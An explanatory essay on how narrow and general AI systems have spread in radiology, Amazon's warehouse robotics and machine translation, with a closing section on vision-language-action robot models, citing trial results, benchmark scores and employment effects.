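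In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States and blames regulation. The company has an interest in that explanation. The figure could also be low because most of the tools cover too little of the work for hospitals to adopt them.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The best evidence for narrow tools comes from breast screening, where nearly the whole task is to decide whether a woman needs further tests. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for regular mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026)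 reports the final results.

The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Transpara also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

| Outcome | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
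| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

An *interval cancer* is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial's main purpose was to check that AI support didn't increase the rate of these cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below the 20% increase the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so the trial rules out a large increase but doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

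The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. At the rates in the table, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. Some would presumably have been found at a later screening, when they were larger, while others might never have caused harm. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, since invasive cancers can spread, but it doesn't show how many needed treatment. The higher sensitivity doesn't show this either, because every cancer found at screening raises it, whether or not the cancer was dangerous.

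Almost all the saving in work came from dropping the second reader. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, or 45% fewer. Countries where one radiologist already reads each mammogram can't save work this way, though they may still find more cancers. In a South Korean study of single reading, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

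A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, compared standard double reading with what would have happened if AI had done the initial reading alone. The AI found 98% as many cancers as double reading, with a confidence interval from 93% to 104%. A conference of radiologists still discussed the flagged mammograms, so the result supports automating the initial reading more than the decision.

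### Software that reports alone

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which issues the final report on a chest X-ray if it finds nothing abnormal. It passes every other X-ray to a radiologist. Oxipit limited both the type of scan ChestLink reads and the conclusion it can report on its own, so the system never has to diagnose what is wrong with a patient.

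Danish researchers led by Louis Plesner tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients and published the results in 2023. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. It would have issued 130 reports by itself, about 8.5% of the total, and ten of those would have wrongly described an abnormal X-ray as normal. It still missed far fewer abnormal X-rays than the hospitals' own reports, which had identified only 72% of them. Oxipit could automate more of the work by letting ChestLink clear X-rays with less certainty, but it would then miss more disease.

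LumineticsCore, the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised, is used outside radiology, to check photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. It is similarly narrow: it tests for one disease in adults already diagnosed with diabetes, and its result is either a referral to a specialist or advice to test again later.

### General models against radiologists

A user can show a general-purpose model any scan and ask any question about it, so in principle it avoids the gaps between narrow tools. But in September 2025, the best model scored only about 30% on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a set of hard cases from Ashoka University in India, while radiologists scored 83%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51% for Google's new model and 45% for trainees.

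RadLE 2.0, a revised test from 2026, evaluated 16 general and medical models on 200 cases. The best models nearly matched radiologists in raw accuracy, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The main score also accounts for confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

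Suppose one model answers 100 cases with full confidence and gets 60 right. Each mistake cancels out a correct answer, so its net score is 20 correct answers. A second model gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines the other 40, so its net score is 40, despite making fewer correct diagnoses. The second is more useful to a hospital, which can send the declined cases to a radiologist. The scoring is still lenient on mistakes, because a missed cancer usually does more harm than one correct answer does good.

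The gap was wider on routine categories. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) compared four general models with three radiologists on mammograms. The radiologists chose the right category on a five-level scale of suspicion 57–67% of the time, and the models 31–45%. In 85–90% of cases, the radiologists correctly judged whether the patient needed a biopsy, compared with 61–75% for the models. The best models came close to the radiologists at estimating the probability of cancer, but they had specially prepared images that the radiologists didn't use.

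General models, like narrow tools, can miss a second finding. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 real cases to seven leading systems and concluded that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. They had picked cases with features that defeat pattern-matching, so the results don't measure how the models perform on an average day. But hospitals would want a general model's breadth to guard against missing a second finding, and a model that stops at the first offers little of that protection.

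Training on large numbers of hospital scans seems to help. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies from routine care. It beat both general-purpose and specialised medical models at diagnosing abnormalities and writing full reports. Hollon says the general models' developers lack access to private clinical scans. Harrison.ai's own tests on mammograms, described in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), had more mixed results. The strongest version of its radiology model scored 77.8% for findings and diagnoses, but the standard version scored 64.9%, below the 67.6% scored by MedGemma, a medical model from Google.

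In RadLE 2.0, the models trained specifically for medicine did worse than the best general ones and often gave wrong answers confidently, which is evidence against specialised training. Neuro-VL's advantage may come from the amount of hospital data it was trained on, or from being tested on the same kind of scan. It is narrow in its training and in the part of the body it covers, but within those limits it does much more of a radiologist's work than an aneurysm detector does.

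Approved products have begun to combine broad training with a narrow job. In 2026 the FDA cleared a tool from the company Aidoc that uses a foundation model to pick out urgent scans, IntuitionLabs reports. Software that drafts whole reports is at an earlier stage of approval. The Congressional Research Service found no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised by June 2026. In November the agency gave Harrison.ai's report-drafting software a "breakthrough" designation, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation brings priority review but isn't clearance. Aidoc's equivalent, First Read, was still investigational at the end of that month, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

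### Why radiology kept its specialists

Automating either radiology or driving requires a low error rate, official approval and the ability to handle many kinds of rare cases. Waymo removed the driver within a limited area, but radiology departments adopted tools that do part of the job and kept their radiologists.

One reason is that reading scans splits easily into separate tasks. A program that only finds aneurysms is useful, whereas one that only recognises stop signs can't drive a car. Scans can also wait for a radiologist, so ChestLink is useful even if it passes on more than nine X-rays in ten. A car that needed help at nine junctions in ten would still need a driver. Radiology therefore supports the claim that narrow AI is enough for tasks that can be separated from the rest of a job, but it isn't yet evidence that many narrow tools together can replace the person who does the job.

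Payment rules also favour human reading. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. A hospital that relied on software alone would lose that payment, whereas a taxi company saves a wage by removing the driver. Hospitals would therefore have had a reason to keep radiologists even if the software had become excellent, so radiologists' continued employment is poor evidence about what AI can do. But the payment rule can't explain why general models scored below radiologists in tests that didn't involve billing.

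Keeping a doctor in charge helps only if the doctor notices the software's mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which persuasive explanations from a language model could lead readers of chest scans to accept wrong suggestions, though expertise seemed to offer some protection. Some evidence suggests that relying on AI also erodes expertise. The Decoder describes a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

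The risk may be greatest for trainees who have never worked without AI. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes. If software takes over the easy scans, hospitals may have to give some of them back to trainees for practice, which would use up part of the time the software saves.

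## Amazon's warehouses: robots in a controlled building

Amazon owns its warehouses, so it can redesign them to suit its robots, whereas a hospital can't choose its patients' illnesses and Waymo can't choose who walks across the street. Redesigning the building has worked very well for moving shelves, but less well for handling the products on them, which come from outside.

### Shelves that come to the worker

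In March 2012 Amazon agreed to buy the robot maker Kiva Systems for about $775 million, according to BTW Media. A Kiva robot is a low, wheeled machine that drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a station at the edge of the storage area. A worker there takes out the item a customer ordered, and the robot carries the shelves away. Workers no longer have to walk the aisles, and because they still pick out the items by hand, the robot doesn't have to recognise or grip products.

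The building makes navigation easy. The robots read coded markers on the floor to find their position, central software assigns their trips along a fixed network of paths, and Amazon tightly controls who can enter the area.

Like a geofence, this closed floor limits where a machine may operate. Waymo can keep its taxis inside a geofence and off some kinds of road, but cyclists and road crews can still enter the area. Amazon also keeps people out, and it chose the floor, the shelves and nearly everything that moves there, which removes most sources of surprise.

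Unexpected problems still occur in the warehouses. BTW Media describes a 2019 MIT project with Amazon on fallen products, spills, broken-down robots and dirty floor markers. Staff may have to close an area much larger than the problem itself so they can enter safely, which blocks routes and leaves pickers waiting.

Amazon has also begun to use robots among people. Its Proteus robot moves carts at 25 US warehouses, though Amazon first used it only near the loading docks. Amazon is testing a version that takes instructions in ordinary language and plans to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027, according to Warehouse Automation's *Amazon Unveils Next-Generation of Robots*.

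### Why picking single items stayed hard

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) explains that one warehouse can hold more than a million different products and that new ones arrive all the time. Amazon knows the products' weights and dimensions only approximately.

Picking is difficult partly because Amazon stores products in a way that makes moving the shelves efficient. It spreads products almost at random across the shelves, so that several stations rarely need the same shelves at once, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). It packs the fabric compartments tightly to save space and stretches elastic bands across the front so that nothing falls out while the shelves move. A robot arm therefore has to find its target behind semi-transparent bands, often underneath or behind something else.

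In 2015, Amazon invited researchers to work on a simpler version of the problem. In the first Amazon Picking Challenge, each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 items from a shelf of 25 products that the teams knew in advance. The winner, from the Technische Universität Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one, according to Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*. The 26 teams together picked only 36 of a possible 312 items, and about half of them scored zero.

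Most of the sensors failed on a pencil cup made of black wire mesh. Rubber ducks sometimes arrived in a plastic bag, which greatly changed what the cameras recorded. The crayon boxes came in two designs. The organisers let each team choose the version it preferred, but a working warehouse has to handle both.

The robots improved quickly. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the top ten teams' average picking score rose by 38% in a year, even though the shelves were more cluttered. In 2017 the teams did not see half of the items until 45 minutes before each run. According to Park, Kulick and colleagues in *Vulcan Pick*, the winning method gripped its target 72% of the time and took 30 seconds per attempt, which works out to about 86 successful picks an hour.

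### Sparrow and Vulcan

In November 2022, Amazon introduced Sparrow, an arm with suction cups that moves single products between containers. According to Vision Systems Design's *Amazon Testing Robotic Arm that Identifies Individual Products* (2022), Sparrow could handle 65% of Amazon's sortable inventory of more than 100 million products, which excludes large goods such as appliances. Amazon now says Sparrow can handle more than 200 million products, but BTW Media points out that this figure doesn't show how often the arm succeeds.

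Robots can pick items from containers more easily than from shelves. When an arm lifts an item straight up, gravity holds the neighbouring items down, but when it pulls one sideways off a shelf, friction can drag others out with it. Amazon's newer Sequoia storage system keeps stock in containers, another change to the surroundings that reduces the skill a robot needs.

But most of the fabric shelves are still in use, and Amazon built Vulcan, a robot that can sense force, to work with them. One version stows products on the shelves and another picks them.

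In the stowing system, a person first checks each item for damage and removes unsuitable ones such as liquids. Cameras photograph the shelves, and software estimates how much room the robot could make in each compartment. The software then matches one of up to 32 waiting items to one of up to 52 compartments. One machine pulls the elastic bands aside while an arm pushes the contents over with a thin aluminium plank. Small conveyor belts in the arm's gripper then feed the new item into the gap. Amazon's engineers built specialised hardware for each of these movements, all of which a human stower does with two hands.

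In March 2025, the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. In a separate test, the robot's rate rose by about 7% when it used a model that had learned from experience which matches would succeed. The same gain would bring the March rate to about 240, which roughly agrees with a report in Inbound Logistics (2025) that Vulcan had become slightly faster than the average person. Amazon's target is 300 an hour for 80% of items.

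Picking is harder because the robot must remove one particular item. Before Amazon sends a request to Vulcan, software examines photographs of the compartment and diverts difficult cases to people. The robot could find no safe way to pick the item in more than 60% of cases without this filter, and in less than 20% with it.

Park and colleagues report on 6,561 requests that passed the filter at one warehouse between January and March 2025. Vulcan attempted 5,157 of them and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of its attempts but only 71.5% of the requests that passed. The system is meant to handle up to 80% of all customer requests. If 80% of all requests passed the filter and Vulcan completed 71.5% of those, people would still have to pick 43% of the items.

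### Training across many warehouses

In August 2024 Amazon hired the founders of Covariant, a Californian company that made software for warehouse arms, along with about a quarter of its staff, and licensed its models. Covariant had trained one picking model on data from many customers' warehouses. Pooling data in this way should help with the long tail. A product that turns up once a year in each of 100 warehouses would appear in the shared data about twice a week. (Developers of general robot models hope for a similar benefit outside warehouses.)

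Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, said in October 2026 that Sparrow now uses foundation models to handle the variety of products, 虎嗅网 reports. But handling a larger range of products doesn't show how much the broader training has reduced Sparrow's failures, or how much of any improvement came from Covariant.

There is better evidence for narrow training, in which a model learns from a single job. Amazon's Robin arm picks wrapped parcels from a pile on a conveyor belt. Engineers trained a small model on Robin's own records to predict which grip would work. In a live trial published in 2023, Robin succeeded on 93.73% of picks with the model and 92.28% with the best hand-written rule, so the model reduced failures by about 19%.

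Vulcan's picking filter combines broad and narrow training. It uses Depth Anything, a general model that estimates distances from ordinary photographs. Amazon's engineers trained the model further to estimate the depth of a compartment's contents behind the elastic bands.

Amazon developed *DeepFleet* (2025), a group of models for the robots that carry shelves, and trained them on the movements of hundreds of thousands of its robots. Amazon calls them foundation models, but their training data is far narrower than a language model's. GeekWire reports that DeepFleet makes the robots' travel 10% more efficient. The research paper tests how accurately the models predict the robots' movements over the next 60 seconds. Accurate predictions could help Amazon avoid congestion, but they don't confirm the 10% figure.

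Amazon has also dropped a prominent project, Blue Jay, which coordinated several robotic arms at one station. Amazon announced it in October 2025. According to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon was no longer using Blue Jay by 25 February 2026 but planned to keep using the underlying technology.

### A million robots and 1.5 million employees

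By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots and more than 1.5 million full-time and part-time employees, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). Most of the robots move things around. Only a few thousand, less than 1% of the fleet, are arms that can pick up a product or parcel. Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms during 2026 and to expand its use of Vulcan in 2027.

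People still do most of the picking and stowing. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Vulcan worked in only a couple of warehouses and served only the top and bottom shelves, which people must crouch or climb a stepladder to reach. People also pack orders, check incoming goods and handle whatever the robots can't, while technicians repair the machines. Relatively few jobs involve repairing or supervising robots. HR Grapevine (2025) quoted a manager at one heavily automated warehouse as saying that only 100 of its 2,500 employees oversaw robots.

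Robots have also changed people's work. 凤凰网 describes a 2025 study in the *ILR Review* that found 40% fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries linked to repetitive movement. Workers in the robotic warehouses walk and lift less but repeat the same motions faster.

Amazon may need fewer new workers as its robot arms improve. Internal documents seen by the New York Times projected that robots would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item (Fortune, 2025). Amazon responded that the documents gave one team's view and didn't represent its overall hiring strategy.

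### Why cheap mistakes weren't enough

A robot arm that loses its grip can usually try again, or a person can take over. Amazon also needs no public permit to run the arm, although workplace-safety law still applies. Yet more than 11 years after the first Picking Challenge, Amazon still has only a few thousand arms. Picking should have advanced much faster if low error tolerance and regulation were the only reasons self-driving cars have progressed slowly.

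One reason is that some of an arm's mistakes are expensive. Hudson and colleagues had people check the results of 100,000 stowing attempts. The last column of the table applies the rates they found to the 14 billion items that Amazon's workers stow by hand each year.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | At 14 billion attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Successful stow | 85.9% | 12 billion |
| Item stays safely in the gripper | 9.3% | 1.3 billion |
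| Item falls on the floor | 3.8% | 530 million |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% | 115 million |
| Damaged item | 0.24% | 34 million |

The robot can try again if the item is still in its gripper, but someone has to pick the item up if it falls on the floor. Hudson and colleagues warn that the system will be commercially viable only if damage is very rare.

Even harmless failures take time. A stow that fails safely takes 18 to 20 seconds, compared with 11 to 14 for a successful one. When Vulcan rejects a pick, another robot has to carry the shelves to a person, which can add to congestion. A robot that retries often can't keep up with a person who stows 243 items an hour.

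Robots also practise much more slowly than coding agents can. At 224 stows an hour for 20 hours a day, one robot takes about 22 days to complete 100,000. Simulation helps less with soft goods, which bend and shift unpredictably, so the Vulcan team collected data from real robots. Human workers' stows are probably less useful as training data than human driving is, because a car can record its driver's steering and braking, while a warehouse has no comparable record of the forces in a worker's hands.

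Amazon still benefited a great deal from being able to tolerate errors. In the Robin trial, Amazon gave each of six methods about 1.16 million live picks, and the two compared above failed about 162,000 times between them. No taxi company could run such an experiment if the failures were collisions. Amazon could also use Vulcan on real orders when it completed only 71.5% of its requests.

But how fast a robot improves also depends on how quickly it can practise and how varied its work is. Self-driving cars too have to practise in the physical world and handle many rare situations, so they would probably have taken years to develop even if their crashes had been harmless.

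## Translation: from specialised systems to general language models

Amazon's robots improve slowly, in part because they have to practise on real objects. Translation software can learn from text that people have already written, and its users can usually tolerate a bad sentence. Translation software was also a mature product when general-purpose language models arrived, so the two kinds of system competed for the same work.

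In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English, and its promoters expected machine translation to be solved within three to five years. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. "Pen" must mean a playpen here, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a computer would need a universal encyclopaedia to get such sentences right, and he dismissed the idea of giving it one as fantasy. His was an early version of the argument that a narrow job can require general intelligence.

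Engineers made a lot of progress on machine translation without the encyclopaedia. From around 1990 they used statistics drawn from human translations, and in the mid-2010s they switched to neural networks.

### Paired sentences and ordinary text

A dedicated neural translator learns from sentences paired with their translations, from sources such as European Parliament debates, United Nations documents and film subtitles. One part of the network turns the source sentence into numbers, and another writes the translation a word at a time. If *x* is the source and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the words a human translator chose, training reduces the sum of −ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁). Giving the translator's next word a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to this sum, while giving it 90% adds 0.11. The network learns about the world only from these pairs.

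A language model calculates the same kind of probability, but it predicts the next piece of any text from what came before. Web pages include translations, phrasebooks and discussions of foreign words, so a model that gets good at predicting them also learns to translate. A user gives the model an instruction and the source text, and it continues with the translation.

### The yearly contest

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest on fresh texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's judging. For most language pairs, bilingual judges marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The organisers averaged the scores and used a statistical test to group systems that the judges couldn't reliably separate.

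The organisers titled their 2023 report "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". A year later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, was in the top group for nine of 11 language pairs. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16. The organisers gave it the same plain instruction as every other language model they tested, with no sample translations.

Judges scored a commercial translation service, which the organisers call ONLINE-B to hide its name, in only six of the 16 pairs, all of them from English. In the other ten, no such service made the shortlist, which the organisers based on automatic scores. The table also includes NLLB, a dedicated translation network from Meta.

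| Into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | ONLINE-B | NLLB | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 47.8 | 51.8 | 24.1 | 87.5 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 53.0 | 60.2 | Not judged | 83.1 |
| Serbian | 94.2 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 53.5 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 79.3 | 78.0 | Not judged | 89.2 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 83.2 | 67.2 | 75.6 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 55.7 | 1.7 | Not judged | 78.5 |

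Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, concluded that commercial engines scored below language models on every task. This holds for the best language models, but one commercial engine, ONLINE-B, beat Claude 4 in Icelandic, Estonian and Serbian. The large gap in Egyptian Arabic probably arose because many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the dialect. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0 there, close to the human translator's score.

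Human translators ranked first without a tie in five language pairs: English into Icelandic, Estonian, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic, and Japanese into Chinese. Nobody did well in Maasai, where Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translator 9.6. The Maasai judges also agreed so little with one another (a correlation of 0.17) that the ranking is unreliable.

Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that included them, but this may reflect the judges' skill as much as the machines'. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that highly skilled translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's judges had marked, while the judges had marked only 21% of the errors that the translators found.

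For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every submission instead of dropping the weaker ones by automatic score. *In the Blind* (2026), a reanalysis of the published scores by a participating team, ranks human translation from scratch first, whether one averages over passages or whole documents. The six strongest machine systems it uses for comparison include Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. So general models have clearly overtaken the older dedicated systems, but good human translators still seem to have a small lead.

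### The racehorse and the nurses

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) discusses a passage from the 2026 contest in which someone says that "he" was "travelling beautifully" today, and that they will never know where they would have ended up. "He" is apparently a racehorse, though the passage never mentions one. The obvious Czech verb for "travel" means going on a journey. Google Translate used it, and the judges gave the translation 70. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that he "ran" beautifully and scored 90 and 100 respectively. The human translator wrote "galloped" and scored 90.

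Choosing "ran" takes some knowledge of how people talk about racing and attention to the rest of the passage. A dedicated system can learn this only if its paired sentences include enough about racing, whereas a language model can learn it from untranslated English articles. The literal version scored highest of the four on an automatic metric, so a developer relying on that metric wouldn't have noticed the improvement.

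General models don't always apply relevant information when they translate. Google Translate, Gemini and GPT all used a feminine Czech word for "nurses" in "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", although the models could presumably have answered correctly if asked whether men hold the men's record. Zouhar and colleagues collected 3,456 such examples, in 109 languages, because leading systems got them wrong, so the collection shows that these failures occur but not how often.

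Translators also need to know what the reader wants, and users can tell a general model this directly. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems would use the terms in a customer's glossary. Most of the language models scored above 80, while DeepL scored 47.8 and Google Translate 38.1.

Some of the missing context is outside the text. *In the Blind* reports that in the 2026 contest, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots.

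### Small translators made from general models

Developers have since begun turning general models back into specialists. A large general model is expensive to run for a simple job like translating a product page, which leaves most of its abilities unused. In the 2025 contest, the two best systems for English into Chinese were Algharb and Shy-hunyuan-MT, built from general models with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They scored 88.4 and 88.2, against 83.8 for Gemini and 82.1 for the human translator. Their specialisation had limits, however, and Shy-hunyuan-MT scored only 1.7 in Bhojpuri.

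The company Cohere made North Small Translate from its general model Command A+. Engineers first trained the model to follow instructions in more languages, then trained it on selected translations, most of them machine-made. Next, the model drafted a translation, a second model marked the errors and a third corrected them, for up to ten rounds. The engineers then trained the model to favour the corrected version over its own draft. They followed this with reinforcement learning, using a language model as the judge, and a light final stage to repair a few languages that the reinforcement learning had made worse. A quality score assigned by a language model rose from 71.3 after the first stage to 81.8 after the last.

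Rare cases were a problem in translation too. After the first stage, the model could translate more than 90% of its training documents without major errors, so it had little left to learn from them. Cohere's engineers used software to discard the easy documents and keep the ones the model got wrong. Waymo and other driving companies also search their records for rare scenes, but a translation company can test its model on a million difficult sentences without putting anyone at risk.

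The measured benefit of specialisation depends on the test texts and the scoring method. North Small Translate, a specialised model, scored 83.6 on the 2026 contest texts with a language model as judge, compared with 76.5 for Command A+ and 81.4 for DeepL. On older texts with a different automatic metric, both Command A+ and DeepL scored slightly higher than North Small Translate. Such metrics can overstate a system's quality. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one of the language pairs in 2025, but human judges ranked it well below first in several, probably because its makers had used similar metrics in training.

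The same caution applies to *Hy-MT3* (2026), which presents a family of models that the Chinese company Tencent built only for translation. The largest uses about 3 billion parameters at a time. It scored 88.5 on Tencent's own automatic scale, just ahead of the much larger general model Qwen3.8-Max at 88.0. The best general models did better when they reasoned before answering, scoring up to 94.1. Tencent's smallest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored 75.1, compared with 71.1 for Microsoft Translator.

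Human judges rated some earlier specialists less favourably. *In the Blind* used several models to translate each document and automatic metrics to choose among the results. Human judges rated the chosen translations from GPT-5.5 or Gemini about level with those of the six strongest systems, but chosen translations from open models, usually translation specialists, scored 14 to 17 points below all six on the same passages. The metrics may have selected translations that they scored too highly, so the true gap between the models could be smaller.

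These specialists still beat the older kind of dedicated system. In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), native speakers compared six systems blind. Tower+, a language model tuned for translation, came first in all seven languages tested, and the dedicated OPUS-MT was clearly behind the language models in French, Italian and Spanish. Only one person rated each language, using ten documents. The specialists do as narrow a job as OPUS-MT, and their advantage seems to come from broader training.

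### Translators' work and pay

Translators began losing work before general models took over. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared parts of the United States that used Google Translate to different degrees between 2010 and 2023. For each additional percentage point of use, translators' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points more slowly. They estimated that the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs without Google Translate. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so a specialised system with obvious faults was already good enough to replace some paid work.

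The evidence on general models is weaker. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Members chose whether to answer, so those who had lost work may be overrepresented.

Many translators now correct machine output instead of translating from scratch. This is faster but may produce worse translations. In the 2026 contest, human translations from scratch ranked first under both methods of averaging, while machine drafts corrected by people ranked second under one and eighth under the other. The comparison is inexact because the two groups covered partly different texts, but translators may well leave in phrasing that they would not have chosen themselves.

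The law still requires people for some translation and interpreting. US federal courts use certified interpreters, and many countries accept translations of official documents only from sworn translators. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical texts, such as those affecting a patient's rights or care. In these cases a mistake has serious consequences and the reader can't detect it. Similar rules protect most of radiologists' work but only a small part of translators' work.

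No such rule protects literary translators, and machine translations scored highest on literary texts in the 2025 contest. But the English literary material was two chapters of amateur fiction, and the organisers hadn't selected it for difficulty, as they had with the news texts. Judges who count errors may also give full marks to a translation that has lost the author's voice.

### Whether driving could have gone the same way

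General models went from "not quite there yet" to the top of most WMT rankings in two years. They needed no approval, and a user could switch to one between two sentences. They also didn't have to be very reliable, because many people will use a translator with an error rate that no city would accept in a taxi. Tencent found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of its previous translator's outputs on 5,000 real-world samples. *Hy-MT3* cut mistranslations by 43%, which would still leave them in about a third of outputs.

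Driverless cars would surely have reached the public sooner, even with their faults, if crashes had been harmless and permits unnecessary. But Amazon's picking robots had much the same freedom and still improved slowly, so low stakes alone don't explain what happened in translation.

The supply of data may matter more. The web is full of finished translations, so a language model has already trained on examples of the task before anyone asks it to translate. The web also has plenty of driving videos, but they rarely record what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. Tesla and Wayve have such recordings, though a model trained on them learns more about driving than about the world in general. A translator can also take several seconds over a sentence, while Wayve's network has to process new sensor data ten times a second.

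So even under translation's conditions, a general model probably couldn't have taken over driving just by following instructions. It seems more plausible that a company would train a broad model first and then make a fast specialist from it, as with the small translators. Waymo already does part of this with Gemini, even though driving involves crashes and permits.

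## Robot foundation models: whether general training reduces rare failures

Many robot developers train a broad model first and then adapt it to a job such as folding boxes. If the broad training also prepared robots for situations that nobody had recorded, developers could adapt them to each new job without most of the one-by-one fixing of faults that took so long with self-driving cars.

Enthusiasts often merge three claims about general training. It may help a robot do better on a new job after the same amount of practice. It may reduce the data that a new job needs. And it may make the finished robot fail less often in rare situations. The third claim matters most for the comparison with driving, but it has the weakest evidence.

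### How a vision-language-action model works

In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, the first *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains that Google started with PaLM-E, a language model that could also process images, and trained it further on robot demonstrations. People produced these demonstrations over 17 months by steering 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 kitchen tasks.

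RT-2 answered each camera image with a string of numbers, written as text, that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far to open it. The robot moved a few inches and sent a new image, sometimes repeating this dozens of times for one task. When researchers asked the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it moved the can towards a photograph of her. The robot demonstrations had never included Swift, so that knowledge must have come from the web.

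Writing numbers one after another is slow, so newer models add an output stage that produces a whole short movement at once. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters feeds a smaller network, the "action expert", which plans 50 steps, or one second of motion on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps and then gets a new plan.

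The action expert uses *flow matching*. In training, software mixes a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ω* to get *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*, where *τ* lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference *ω* − *a*. In use, the network starts from pure noise and subtracts part of the predicted difference at each of five steps to produce a usable movement. This helps when people do a task in several ways. If half the demonstrators grasp a mug from the left and half from the right, a network that learned the average would reach for the middle, whereas one trained with flow matching can choose one side.

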